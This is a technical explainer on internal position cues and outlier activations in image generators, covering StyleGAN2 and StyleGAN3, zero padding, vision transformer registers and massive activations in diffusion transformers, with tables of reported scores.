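None of these scores measures whether teeth follow the head. The evidence for that is a video and still pictures, and the final design removed progressive growing and changed both networks at once, which makes the effect of removing growing hard to isolate. Growing probably contributed to the fault, but it wasn't the only cause of misplaced detail, because aliasing still makes details in StyleGAN2 stick to the pixel grid.

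Output skips also let the team measure how much each resolution contributes to the image. They took the colour image from each resolution, calculated the standard deviation of its pixel values over 1,024 random w vectors, and scaled the results to add up to 100%. They plotted these shares over training but did not print the percentages. Low resolutions contributed most at first and higher ones gradually took over, the same order that progressive growing had imposed by hand. The measurement revealed the shortfall at 1024×1024 that led the team to enlarge the network.

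The enlargement applied to every resolution from 64×64 upwards and increased the generator from 25 to 30 million weights. Enlarging the original StyleGAN lowered its FID only from 4.40 to 3.98, compared with 2.84 for StyleGAN2, so capacity explains only part of the difference in FID between the two designs.

### Oversized values in transformers

Transformers also develop a few values far larger than the rest. In vision, this was first described in detail for models that analyse images. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) measured each token's norm, the overall size of the list of numbers for one patch. In DINOv2, a large model, most norms lay between 0 and 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These high-norm tokens mostly represented plain background patches that resembled their neighbours. They appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only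 after about a third of training.

Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on single tokens to find out what the high-norm tokens contained. The classifiers found a patch's position correctly for 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones. They identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 79.1% accuracy from high-norm tokens, compared with 17.1% from ordinary ones. The researchers concluded that the model uses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. To test this, they gave the model a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and that the model discards at the end. When they retrained with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. DINOv2's score on one benchmark for finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4, though another model, OpenCLIP, got slightly worse.

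*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes how to remove the oversized tokens without retraining, by editing the activations of the neurons that create them. The definition of "oversized" also matters when researchers compare models. Darcet and colleagues chose a norm of 150 as the cutoff because the norms in DINOv2 fell into two separate groups. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) labels the top 2% of each model's tokens as outliers, so it would flag some tokens even in a model with no unusual ones.

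The closest parallel to the droplet comes from language models, many of which divide a token's numbers by their root mean square. Suppose a token has 1,000 channels, 999 of size 1 and one of size 100. The root mean square is about 3.3, so the other 999 come out at 0.30 instead of 1. The droplet works by the same arithmetic, applied across positions instead of channels. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) presents evidence that language models use outliers in this way to rescale their other features. Removing the outliers damaged the models, but when the models were given an explicit way to rescale, the outliers shrank and performance held up or improved. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), two changes to the normalisation suppressed the spikes but left attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever they contain. Spikes and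 sinks often occur together, but neither requires the other.

### Massive activations in diffusion transformers

In diffusion transformers, by contrast, the large values appear in every image token, in a few fixed channels. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) defines an activation as massive if it is about 100 times the median of its feature map. These activations vary little across the image relative to their average, so they hold little information about any particular location.

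*Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports massive activations in channel 810 of Stable Diffusion 3. The channel's value stayed near 150 across 1,000 prompts but rose steadily during denoising. The model's adaptive layer normalisation, which computes a scale for each channel from the denoising step and the prompt, also produces its largest scaling factor in channel 810.

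Gan and colleagues then set the massive channels to zero in one layer and let the remaining layers run. The objects, colours and layout stayed the same, but textures, eyes and hair deteriorated. The altered images beat the originals in 46.2% and 51.2% of comparisons on two measures of how well a picture matches its prompt, but in only 2.8% and 7.8% on two measures of visual appeal. The researchers treat the appeal measures as measures of local detail, but those measures score general appeal, so the evidence for detail in particular rests more on the pictures. A follow-up paper, *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports that disturbing an equal number of other channels had a much weaker effect.

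Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, concluded instead that massive activations carry the content of the image as well as its detail. In five recent models, they zeroed the channels with the largest average values at every layer and every denoising step. Image quality and agreement with the prompt fell sharply, while zeroing the same number of the weakest channels had little effect. When they copied large channels from the generation of one prompt into that of another, the image moved towards the first prompt.

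Differences between the experiments could explain much of this disagreement. Gan and colleagues intervened in one layer, so later layers could partly restore the missing values, while Turri and colleagues intervened in every layer. The copying experiment worked best with 1,024 channels in four of the models and 512 in the fifth, far more than the handful that Gan and colleagues studied. It is good evidence that this larger group carries content, but it provides little evidence about the few most extreme channels.

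Zeroing is also a crude test for such channels. These models use layer normalisation, which divides a token's values by their standard deviation across channels, so removing a huge value makes all the others larger after normalisation. In the example with 1,000 channels, they would go from 0.30 to 1. The picture could get worse because the channel's information is gone or because the other values are too large. Setting the channel to its average value would remove only its variation and keep the scale roughly right, which would help to tell these causes apart.

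Researchers also disagree about whether diffusion transformers develop the high-norm patch tokens that Darcet and colleagues described. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports such tokens, especially in the middle layers, and finds that trained registers largely remove them and improve the images. *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports uniform norms across patch tokens in models without registers. When registers were added, they developed high norms and the patch-token norms fell.

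## Zero padding as an unintended source of position

Zero padding gives convolutional generators an unintended source of information about position. Each layer adds zeros around the edge of its input to keep the grid from shrinking. These zeros also make the border different from the interior, and later layers can use the difference to determine where in the image a pixel lies.

### How the border marks positions

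A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so shifting its input one pixel to the right shifts its output one pixel to the right. This property is called translation equivariance. If the input is identical everywhere, so is the output, and if the input is random noise with the same statistics everywhere, the output's statistics are also the same everywhere. A generator built only from such layers and fed only noise would have no way to put the sky above the ground.

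The border breaks this rule. A 3×3 patch centred on an edge pixel reaches one pixel past the grid, and the layer needs some value there. Most networks use zero. Take a row of eight ones and the kernel [1,1,1], which adds each value to its two neighbours:

| Stage | Values |
|---|---|
| Input | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| After layer 1 | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 |
| After layer 2 | 5, 8, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 5 |
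| After layer 3 | 13, 22, 26, 27, 27, 26, 22, 13 |

Each layer carries the border signal one pixel further inward. After three layers, the four positions in each half have four different values, which encode the distance to the nearest edge and can be used by later layers. The two halves mirror each other because this kernel is symmetric. The kernel [1,1,0], which adds only the left neighbour, gives 1,2,2,2,2,2,2,2 and marks only the left edge. A trained layer has hundreds of kernels, enough to distinguish all four sides. With circular padding, which treats the last value in the row as the neighbour of the first, the original kernel outputs 3 everywhere in the first layer and nothing marks the edge.

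The signal is weaker away from the border. After layer 3, neighbouring values differ by 9 at the edge but only by 1 near the middle. On a large grid, the middle could stay unaffected by the zeros for many layers, but most GAN generators start on a small grid. At 4×4, zeros affect 12 of the 16 positions in the first layer and the other four in the second, and upsampling then carries the pattern to larger grids.

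Xu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Positional Encoding as Spatial Inductive Bias in GANs*, worked out the same effect for a generator that starts from noise. The average output at position i is

E[y_i] = b + c · Σ_k w_k · 1(k inside the grid)

where w_k are the kernel's weights, b is a constant that the layer adds, c is the average incoming value, and the last factor is 1 for weights that fall on real values and 0 for weights that fall on padding. Without padding, the sum includes every weight at every position, so the average is the same everywhere. With zero padding, some weights drop out near the border. The row of ones is this formula with c = 1 and b = 0. In the first layer c is 0, because the noise averages zero, but the nonlinearity shrinks negative values and so makes the average nonzero for the layers that follow.

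Reflection padding also leaks position. It fills the outside of the map with copies of nearby values, which keeps the average the same at every position but makes values near the border more strongly related to each other than values in the middle. Xu and colleagues argue that circular padding does not leak position, because values from the opposite side of the map are practically independent of those at the edge.

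### Four generators without padding

To find out whether generators use this cue, the team removed the padding from four GANs and retrained them. They enlarged each feature map slightly so that an unpadded convolution would bring it back to the right size.

SinGAN is the simplest case. It trains on a single photograph and generates variations of it from a map of noise alone, so padding should be its only source of position. Trained on a picture of balloons, the standard, padded version drew a sky, a ground and balloons in sensible places. The version without padding drew scattered balloon texture with no overall arrangement. The texture survived because a convolution still relates nearby values. Trained on a school of fish, the standard version drew well-formed fish near the borders and poorer ones in the centre, where the positional cue is weakest. These results were judged from pictures,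 without scores. Removing the padding also required removing a normalisation layer from the discriminator to prevent a colour shift, but a padded SinGAN without that layer kept its layout.

The table gives the scores they reported for the other three generators. They measured DCGAN and Progressive GAN with SWD, the patch-based distance used earlier, and StyleGAN2 with FID. Lower is better for both metrics. DCGAN is an early convolutional GAN, trained here with an improved method.

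| Generator and training images | With padding | Without padding | Without padding, with sine-wave code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, faces (SWD) | 4.15 | 8.53 | 5.69 |
| Progressive GAN, bedrooms (SWD) | 5.96 | 10.08 | 5.37 |
| DCGAN, bedrooms (SWD) | 19.07 | 31.24 | 17.93 |
| StyleGAN2, faces (FID) | 5.68 | 6.13 | 5.86 |

Removing the padding roughly doubled the Progressive GAN's distance on faces, and the faces lost their structure. On bedrooms, the distances rose by more than 60%. This is surprising because both generators begin with a layer that computes a separate value for each position of the first grid, so they already have some information about position.

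Removing padding also changes the upsampling and the grid sizes, so the damage might have had other causes. The last column gives the scores when the team supplied position explicitly, as a set of sine waves at the start of the network, and left everything else unpadded. Much of the damage on faces disappeared, and on bedrooms both generators scored better than the padded originals. Most of the damage therefore probably came from losing position information.

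The scores for StyleGAN2 are less convincing. Its FID rose by 8%, from 5.68 to 6.13. Xu and colleagues averaged each score over three random seeds, but this accounts only for variation in the measurement, not in the training. In the same series, swapping one type of upsampling layer for another, which they describe as having marginal effects, moved the best FID after 10 million training images from 6.32 to 5.79, a shift about as large as the effect of padding. Precision, the share of generated images that resemble real ones, fell from 76.8% to 73.7%, while recall, the share of real variety that the generator covers, rose from 50.5% to 51.7%. They take this as a sign that padding limits variety, but the rise in recall is small for a single run.

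They have better evidence on StyleGAN2 from an experiment that doesn't rely on a score. They replaced the learned 4×4 input of trained generators with the same value at all 16 positions. The style scales are the same at every position, and the noise has the same statistics everywhere, so only padding could distinguish one position from another. The standard generator still produced images with similar structures along the borders, whichever value they used. The generator without padding covered the whole image with one colour or pattern. This shows that padding alone can impose a layout on StyleGAN2's output, though it doesn't measure how much of an ordinary face depends on padding.

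### A learned constant, a coordinate grid or sine waves

With the padding removed, the input is the main remaining source of positional information, so the team compared three input codes in otherwise identical StyleGAN2 generators.

The learned constant is StyleGAN2's own input, with 512 trained numbers for each of the 16 positions. The Cartesian grid has two channels, the horizontal and vertical coordinates, each rising evenly from −1 on one side towards 1 on the other. The sinusoidal code gives each coordinate i pairs of values, sin(ωi) and cos(ωi), at several frequencies ω. Moving a distance φ from any position rotates each pair by the angle ωφ. The sinusoidal code is the phase code from the earlier example with the two-channel generators, while the Cartesian grid is a magnitude code.

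| Input code | One image size, no padding | Three sizes, with padding | Three sizes, no padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned constant | 6.13 | 3.35 | 4.01 |
| Cartesian grid | 6.07 | 3.50 | 3.76 |
| Sine waves | 5.86 | 2.93 | 4.17 |

All numbers are FIDs on faces. The first column is for 256×256 images, and the other two are for 512×512 images from generators trained on three image sizes at once.

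In the first column the codes are nearly tied. The sine waves lead by 0.21, but the Cartesian grid led after 10 million training images, with 6.31 against 6.40 for the sine waves and 6.45 for the constant. The ranking may well be due to chance. A generator with two input channels did about as well as one with 512.

Larger differences appeared when Xu and colleagues made one generator handle several image sizes by enlarging its input code. A learned constant has to be stretched by interpolation. The Cartesian grid is also stretched, so its corners keep their values and its steps become finer. Sine waves can instead continue outwards with the same step between neighbours, and the table gives the results for this version. The sine waves did best with padding. Without it, the Cartesian grid did best at 512×512, but the grid and the constant nearly tied at 256×256 (5.09 and 5.11). Xu and colleagues'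 explanation is that sine waves have no fixed reference points, so they work best when zero padding marks the borders, while the Cartesian grid has reference points of its own.

This comparison isolates the input code better than any other test in the paper, but it doesn't show how the layers after the input encode position. Three generators that received position in different codes reached almost equal FID, but the team scored only finished images. The later layers may have converted all three codes into the same internal pattern, or the sine waves may have persisted deep into the network. StyleGAN3 later addressed both the input code and padding, using sine waves as its input and a 10-pixel margin around its feature maps to keep border padding away from the image.

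### Reading position out of activations

To test whether a layer's activations contain position, researchers freeze the network and train a small read-out, called a probe, to predict coordinates from them. Early studies did this with image classifiers. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (Islam, Jia and Bruce, 2020) trained a single 3×3 convolution to predict a smooth left-to-right gradient from the activations of two classifiers, VGG and ResNet. The predictions' correlation with the true gradient, where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 for VGG and 0.93 for ResNet, compared with 0.01 for a probe applied directly to the image. On blank white images, the correlations rose to 0.87 and 0.99. Blank images contain no cues to position, so the information must come from the network.

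In VGG, the probe scored 0.10 on the first block of layers and 0.66 on the fifth, which is consistent with a signal that moves inward and accumulates. When the team switched off VGG's padding, the score from all blocks together fell from 0.74 to 0.38. They did not retrain VGG afterwards, so part of the fall may come from running the network without the padding it was trained with.

The scores also depend on the probe's kernel size and padding. On VGG, a probe with a 1×1 kernel scored 0.54 and one with a 7×7 kernel scored 0.83. When Islam and colleagues applied the probe to the raw image, padding it with one ring of zeros raised its score from 0.01 to 0.27, and two rings raised it to 0.40. A padded probe will therefore detect position even if the network doesn't encode it.

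Even a good probe shows only that position information is available. Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, tested whether networks use it. They trained small networks to decide whether a red block lay to the left or right of a green one, and placed one class near the top of the image and the other near the bottom, so that vertical position predicted the answer although it was irrelevant to the task. With zero padding, the networks scored 99.8% on test images with the same placement and 8.4% on images with the two positions swapped, so they had mostly learned vertical position instead of left-right order. With circular padding, they scored 73.7% on both.

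Networks with no padding did worst in the swapped test, at 0.2%, whereas *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) reports that networks without padding cannot encode position. The two studies measure different things. An unpadded network has no border signal marking its interior, so a probe finds no coordinates there. But its filters cover edge pixels fewer times than central ones, and some responses to an object near the edge fall outside the grid. A classifier can learn from these missing responses where the object was. In an unpadded generator that begins with noise, the values beyond the final picture are noise like the rest, so there is no such edge.

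In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) used a method that requires no training. They fed an all-zero image to a traffic-light detector and averaged each layer's feature maps. The first layer's average was constant, the second had a one-pixel frame, and in later layers the frame thickened into lines that moved inward. The detector was almost unable to detect traffic lights along one of these lines, and gave a clearly visible one a score of 7%. The identical-constant experiment on StyleGAN2 applies the same idea to a generator.

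*Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) reports that at least 1.5–3% of convolutional filters in classifiers specialise in detecting padding. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) finds that classifiers encode position in the pattern across channels, which survives even when a network averages each feature map over all positions. Generators may store position in the same ways, but these findings are only a guide because a generator has to produce a layout, while a classifier can ignore it.

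To reproduce given photographs more accurately, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *High-fidelity GAN Inversion with Padding Space*, kept the weights of a trained StyleGAN fixed and replaced the padding zeros at coarse resolutions with values that an encoder computed for each photograph. The error on bedrooms fell to 0.054, from 0.099 for an encoder that could not change the padding. They also replaced the constant input, but this step alone improved reconstruction only slightly. When they combined the padding from one face with the latent codes from another, the result had the first face's contour and the second's details, which shows that later layers respond to border values by changing the layout. Ordinary zeros carry no information about a particular face, so in normal use padding can supply only position, not contour.

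### Padding in diffusion models

Diffusion transformers receive explicit position codes, so recent work on padding concerns convolutional diffusion models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a U-Net whose attention layers receive no position code. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation*, concluded that its position information must come from zero padding. They trained a linear probe to predict coordinates, scaled from 0 to 1, from the U-Net's last layer at the first denoising step. The mean squared error was 0.006 with zero padding, 0.022 with repeated edge values, 0.033 with circular padding and 0.036 with reflection. Always guessing the middle of the image would give 0.083. The root-mean-square error was about 8% of the image's width with zero padding and 18% with circular padding.

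Circular padding should leave no position cue, yet the probe still did far better than guessing, probably because it learned from a single image, with the prompt "An Asian girl smiling.", and could use the picture's content as well as the border signal. Zhou's team also swapped the padding in a trained model without retraining it. They tried two more prompts and reported no significant differences, but for a London cityscape their table gives an error of 0.089 with zero padding and 0.048 with circular padding, the opposite of the main result. The 0.089 could be a misprint for 0.0089. The probe gives only modest support to the claim until someone repeats the measurement over many images.

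The same team provided more persuasive evidence by inserting strips of zero padding inside the feature maps, which created extra borders in the middle of the picture. Regions just above a strip became sea or land, and regions just below one became sky. The effect of padding also depended on the denoising step. The error with zero padding rose from 0.006 at the first step to 0.020 at the last, when it equaled the error with circular padding. Comparisons of position codes between two diffusion models should therefore use early steps, when the layout takes shape.

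The cue from zero padding also explains why Stable Diffusion 2.1, which normally generates 512×512 images, tends to repeat objects and jumble the scene at 1024×1024. The centre of the larger image is further from any border, and the probe's error for the central 512×512 region was 0.039. When Zhou and colleagues added soft internal borders, with padding values between zero and the neighbouring activation, that error fell to 0.010. The same method improved image quality at 2048×2048 in SDXL, a larger model, although they combined it with another published adjustment that may have contributed.

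A U-Net meant to work at several sizes can avoid the position cue from zero padding by using circular padding. *Diffusion Models for SU(2) Lattice Gauge Theory in Two Dimensions* (2026) does this to generate physical fields on grids that wrap around, where zero padding would create artificial edges.

Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, offer a way to infer from a trained model's outputs how much positional information it uses. A perfect denoiser would only reproduce its training images, but a convolutional one can't be perfect because it updates each pixel using only the pixel's neighbourhood and applies the same rule everywhere. The best denoiser under these two limits has an exact formula. It compares the patch around each pixel with all patches in the training images and moves the pixel towards the centre pixels of the best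 matches. Zero padding relaxes the second limit, so a patch that touches the border should match only training patches that touch it in the same way. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026) describes this version as having separate sets of patches for the centre, the horizontal edges, the vertical edges and the corners.

Kamb and Ganguli predicted the outputs of small trained models image by image, fitting only the neighbourhood size at each step. On four image datasets, their theory explained a median of 94 to 96% of the variation for the best-predicted architecture. On 32×32 faces, the border-only theory worked best for a ResNet, a convolutional network that keeps one resolution, with a median of 96%. For a U-Net, a theory in which each patch can match only training patches from exactly the same location worked better, with a median of 90%. The U-Net therefore behaved as if every pixel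 had its full coordinates, whereas the ResNet behaved as if pixels had only their relation to the border. The U-Net might do this because every position on its coarse grids is close to an edge, but the analysis compares only outputs and doesn't identify the layers or units that carry the coordinates.

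## From StyleGAN2 to StyleGAN3: removing the cues to the pixel grid

When a face generated by StyleGAN2 moves, much of its hair and skin texture stays at the same pixels. Karras and colleagues called this fault texture sticking and designed StyleGAN3 to remove it. It barely shows in a single picture, so they compared many pictures from neighbouring latent vectors. In one test they averaged pictures of an animal. The average would be blurry everywhere if the fur moved with the animal, but much of StyleGAN2's fur stayed sharp. In another test they moved gradually from one latent vector to another, cut the same short column of pixels from every picture and placed the columns side by side. StyleGAN2's hairs mostly formed horizontal streaks because they had hardly moved.

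When a head moves in a real scene, the nose and the pores on its skin move with it. In StyleGAN2, the coarse layers mainly control whether a fine detail appears and have much less control over exactly where. StyleGAN3 was designed to make every detail take its position, down to a fraction of a pixel, only from coarser features. A layer can fix a detail to a particular pixel only if its input contains some trace of the pixel grid, so the goal was to remove all such traces.

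### Four cues to the grid

Karras and colleagues named four position cues. Image borders provide one through the zero padding described above. Per-pixel noise provides another because the noise grid stays in place when the object moves. Some generators also receive explicit position codes. The fourth cue, aliasing, is the hardest to remove because it comes from the ordinary steps inside each layer.

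For example, the simplest upsampling method turns a 4×4 map into an 8×8 map by copying each value into a 2×2 block. The block pattern remains in the map, so later layers can tell even pixels from odd ones. Each doubling lets the network work out one more binary digit of each pixel coordinate. Smoother methods leave weaker cues, but "Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks" found that a generator can amplify even slight aliasing and combine it over several scales into textures that stay fixed on the screen.

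### A feature map as samples of a wave

Moving an image by half a pixel has no obvious meaning if the image is only a grid of numbers. Karras and colleagues therefore treated each feature map as samples from a continuous signal, and that signal as what the network processes.

Frequency here means the number of full waves across the image. By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, a grid with s points across can represent frequencies up to s/2, so a map 64 points wide can represent frequencies up to 32. If a signal contains no higher frequencies, its samples determine its value everywhere, including between the points. A wave above the limit produces the same samples as a lower-frequency wave. This is aliasing, which *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks (2025)* describes as high frequencies folding into the lower range.

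Neither convolution nor ideal upsampling causes aliasing. A convolution adds up shifted and weighted copies of the signal, and copies of a wave with frequency 3 always add up to a wave with frequency 3. Ideal upsampling only adds sample points to the same signal.

Real upsampling is not ideal and adds false frequencies. For example, a wave of frequency 1 sampled at four points has the values 1, 0, −1, 0. Bilinear upsampling fills each gap with the average of its neighbours, which gives 0.5 between the first two points, where the true wave has 0.71. The resulting eight values are exactly the sum of the original wave, slightly weakened, and a false wave of frequency 3 that is 17% as strong. Engineers measure how much a filter weakens a wave in decibels (dB), where every 20 dB is a factor of 10. The bilinear filter weakens the false wave by about 15 dB relative to the true one. Karras and colleagues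 found that they needed filters that weaken false waves by more than 100 dB, a factor of 100,000.

### A wave that moves the wrong way

Nonlinearities cause aliasing even when the upsampling is perfect, because they create new frequencies. The generator's nonlinearity can create arbitrarily high frequencies because it has a sharp bend at zero. Squaring is a simpler example. Suppose a feature map holds a wave of frequency 3 on eight points and the network squares every value. Since cos²θ = ½ + ½cos 2θ, the squared signal is a constant plus a wave of frequency 6. Eight points can only hold frequencies up to 4, so the wave reappears as one of frequency 8 − 6 = 2.

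Now the object in the picture moves to the right by a distance d, and the input wave moves with it. The squared signal should be

½ + ½cos(2π·6(x − d))

At the eight sample points, x = n/8, this has the same values as

½ + ½cos(2π·2(x + 3d))

The input moved right by d, but the false wave moved left by 3d. The table gives the numbers for a shift of half a grid step.

| Point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
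|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input wave | 1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | −1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Squared | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Input moved right by half a step | 0.38 | 0.38 | −0.92 | 0.92 | −0.38 | −0.38 | 0.92 | −0.92 |
| Squared | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| What the squared map should be if its pattern moved right too | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

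The pattern comes out exactly reversed, high where it should be low, so a detail that a later layer builds on it will not follow the object. The aliasing shows only when the object moves by part of a grid step. If the object moves by a whole step, d is 1/8 and the false wave moves left by 3/8. The wave repeats every 4/8, so this looks the same as moving right by 1/8.

The example also shows how a pattern can become completely fixed in place. Suppose a later layer works on 32 points and multiplies the correct wave of frequency 6 by the false wave of frequency 2. The product contains a wave of frequency 8 in which the shifts −6d and +6d cancel, so its crests stay on the eight original grid points wherever the object moves. A trained generator may not use this particular combination, but ordinary layers can recover the grid from aliased signals.

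The fix is to square the wave on a finer grid of 16 points, which can represent frequency 6 correctly. A low-pass filter, which removes fast waves and keeps slow ones, then deletes everything above frequency 4, and the network drops every second point. Only the constant ½ remains, and it is correct wherever the object moves. This loses the squared wave's fast detail, but the original grid could not represent it anyway.

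*Nonlinearities in Steerable SO(2)-Equivariant CNNs (2021)* describes the same problem in networks built to handle rotations, where nonlinearities create higher frequencies and computing with too few frequencies breaks the symmetry. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance (2022)* proves that, for shifts, the error from aliasing grows with the square of the aliased wave's strength and with the square of the gap between its true frequency and the frequency at which it reappears.

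Aliasing can also be detected directly in the feature maps. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* doubles the resolution of a normalisation layer's input with a near-ideal filter, which leaves the upper half of the frequency range empty, then checks whether the layer adds energy there. The layers that added none were exactly those with a low error under fractional shifts. The test needs no retraining and works even when the images have no visible fault.

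### EQ-T, a score for equivariance

With g for the synthesis network, z₀ for its input, w for the style vector and t for the shift, translation equivariance requires that

g(t[z₀]; w) = t[g(z₀; w)]

Karras and colleagues measure how closely a generator meets this condition with a score called EQ-T:

EQ-T = 10 · log₁₀( I_max² / E[ ( g(t_x[z₀]; w)_c(p) − t_x[g(z₀; w)]_c(p) )² ] )

Here x is a random shift by a whole number of output pixels, up to an eighth of the image width in each direction. The subscript c is a colour channel and p is a pixel in the area both pictures cover. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so the range I_max is 2. E is the average over 50,000 random pairs of style and shift.

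EQ-T is measured in decibels, and higher is better. The typical pixel error (the root mean square) is 2 divided by 10 raised to the power EQ-T/20. A score of 16.23 dB means an error of about 0.31, or about 39 levels on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A score of 63.01 dB means an error of about 0.0014, less than a fifth of one level. In the team's videos, generators with an EQ-T above about 50 dB looked good.

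EQ-R does the same for rotations by a random angle, and rotations look good at about 40 dB. The metric can't be accurate much beyond that, because rotating a pixel grid requires choosing a filter, and the generator's filtering need not match the metric's.

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* criticises whole-pixel metrics such as EQ-T because they miss aliasing, just as moving the squared wave by a whole step did. The criticism is right for full-resolution layers but less serious for a generator's coarse layers, where one output pixel is only a fraction of a step. In a 256×256 picture, one step of a 4×4 grid spans 64 pixels, and EQ-T never shifts the picture by more than 32. The StyleGAN3 team also computed a version with fractional shifts. The two scores agreed up to about 40 dB, after which the fractional one levelled off and never passed 50 dB, probably because of its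 own resampling filter.

### From configuration A to configuration R

Karras and colleagues changed StyleGAN2 in nine steps and trained a generator at each step, keeping the discriminator's design the same. They trained on 256×256 images from FFHQ-U, a version of their 70,000 face photographs in which the faces are not all centred and upright. The table also gives the pixel error that corresponds to each EQ-T.

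| Configuration | FID | EQ-T (dB) | Pixel error | EQ-R (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: StyleGAN2 | 5.14 | – | – | – |
| B: Fourier features as input | 4.79 | 16.23 | 0.31 | 10.81 |
| C: no noise | 4.54 | 15.81 | 0.32 | 10.84 |
| D: simplified generator | 5.21 | 19.47 | 0.21 | 10.41 |
| E: margins and better upsampling | 6.02 | 24.62 | 0.12 | 10.97 |
| F: filtered nonlinearities | 6.35 | 30.60 | 0.059 | 10.81 |
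| G: lower cutoffs | 4.78 | 43.90 | 0.013 | 10.84 |
| H: transformed input | 4.64 | 45.20 | 0.011 | 10.61 |
| T: flexible layers (StyleGAN3-T) | 4.62 | 63.01 | 0.0014 | 13.12 |
| R: rotation equivariance (StyleGAN3-R) | 4.50 | 66.65 | 0.0009 | 40.48 |

**Configuration B** replaces the learned 4×4 input with Fourier features, a fixed set of sine waves with frequencies up to 2. StyleGAN2's input has no equivariance scores because shifting a 4×4 block of arbitrary numbers by a fraction of a step requires approximation. Changing a sine wave's offset shifts it exactly, so the new input made equivariance measurable. Equivariance was poor, and shifting the waves badly damaged the pictures.

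**Configuration C** removes the noise, which had almost no effect on EQ-T.

**Configuration D** shortens the mapping network from eight layers to two and drops style mixing and the path length penalty from training. It also removes the output skips, which made signal strength drift from layer to layer. To correct this, it divides each layer's input by a running average of its size, collected during training and frozen afterwards. This divisor is the same for every image, so a spike in one feature map can't change it, unlike the divisor that produced the droplets in the first StyleGAN.

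**Configuration E** changes how the network handles borders and upsampling. Each layer crops its output to the 10-pixel margin mentioned earlier, and wider margins made no noticeable difference. The ideal upsampling filter is the sinc function, which extends infinitely, so configuration E tapers it smoothly to zero, and each new point depends on six old points along each axis. EQ-T improved but the FID rose by 16%, probably because the filters now limited what the feature maps could contain.

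**Configuration F** handles the nonlinearity as described for the squared wave. The network doubles the resolution, applies the nonlinearity, filters the result and halves the resolution again. This is slow in standard software, and the team's own GPU code made training about ten times faster.

**Configuration G** brought a much larger gain by lowering the filters' cutoff frequency. Practical filters weaken frequencies gradually across a transition band. Image processing commonly centers this band on the grid's limit to keep pictures sharp, but this lets some frequencies above the limit through, and they alias. Karras and colleagues lowered the cutoff until the whole band lay below the limit. In their example, this raised the weakest suppression of any aliasing frequency from 6 dB, which halves its amplitude, to 40 dB, which leaves 1%. They kept the old cutoff in the highest-resolution layers,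 which have to produce sharp detail.

The FID also recovered, from 6.35 to 4.78. Part of this may be due to a larger network, since the team used more feature maps at lower cutoffs. In a later test, doubling the feature maps in StyleGAN3-T cut its FID from 4.62 to 3.80.

**Configuration H** adds a small learned layer that computes a rotation and a translation from w and applies them to the input sine waves, because equivariant layers can't easily tilt or shift the whole picture.

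Configuration T replaces StyleGAN2's fixed schedule of two layers per resolution with 14 layers regardless of image size. The cutoff frequency rises steadily from layer to layer. For 256×256 images, it starts at 2 and grows by a factor of about 1.41 per layer until it reaches 128. The first layer works on a 16×16 grid, which can hold frequencies up to 8, and uses the spare room for a very gentle filter with extreme suppression. The reported suppression in that layer rose from 42 dB to 480 dB. Strong suppression matters most in the coarse layers because their signals contain a lot of detail near the frequency limit. EQ-T rose by 18 dB, so the pixel error fell to about an eighth.

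Configuration R adds equivariance to rotation. It replaces all 3×3 convolutions with 1×1 convolutions, because a 3×3 patch has an orientation and a single pixel does not. Only the upsampling and downsampling filters now spread information between pixels, and in nearly all layers the downsampling filter becomes circularly symmetric. To compensate for the smaller convolutions, configuration R doubles the number of feature maps. Each convolution then has four times as many connections between maps but one weight per connection instead of nine, so it has 56% fewer weights. Training sometimes collapsed early on because the generator learned to add fine detail with a slight delay, which the discriminator could use to identify generated images. Blurring the discriminator's images at the start of training prevented this.

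### What the single changes show

Fourier features alone did not remove the position cues. Configuration B has the same kind of input as StyleGAN3, yet its EQ-T is only about 16 dB, because every later layer adds its own traces of the grid. Xu and colleagues compared input codes in generators whose later layers still aliased, so their results don't show how sine waves would behave in an alias-free network.

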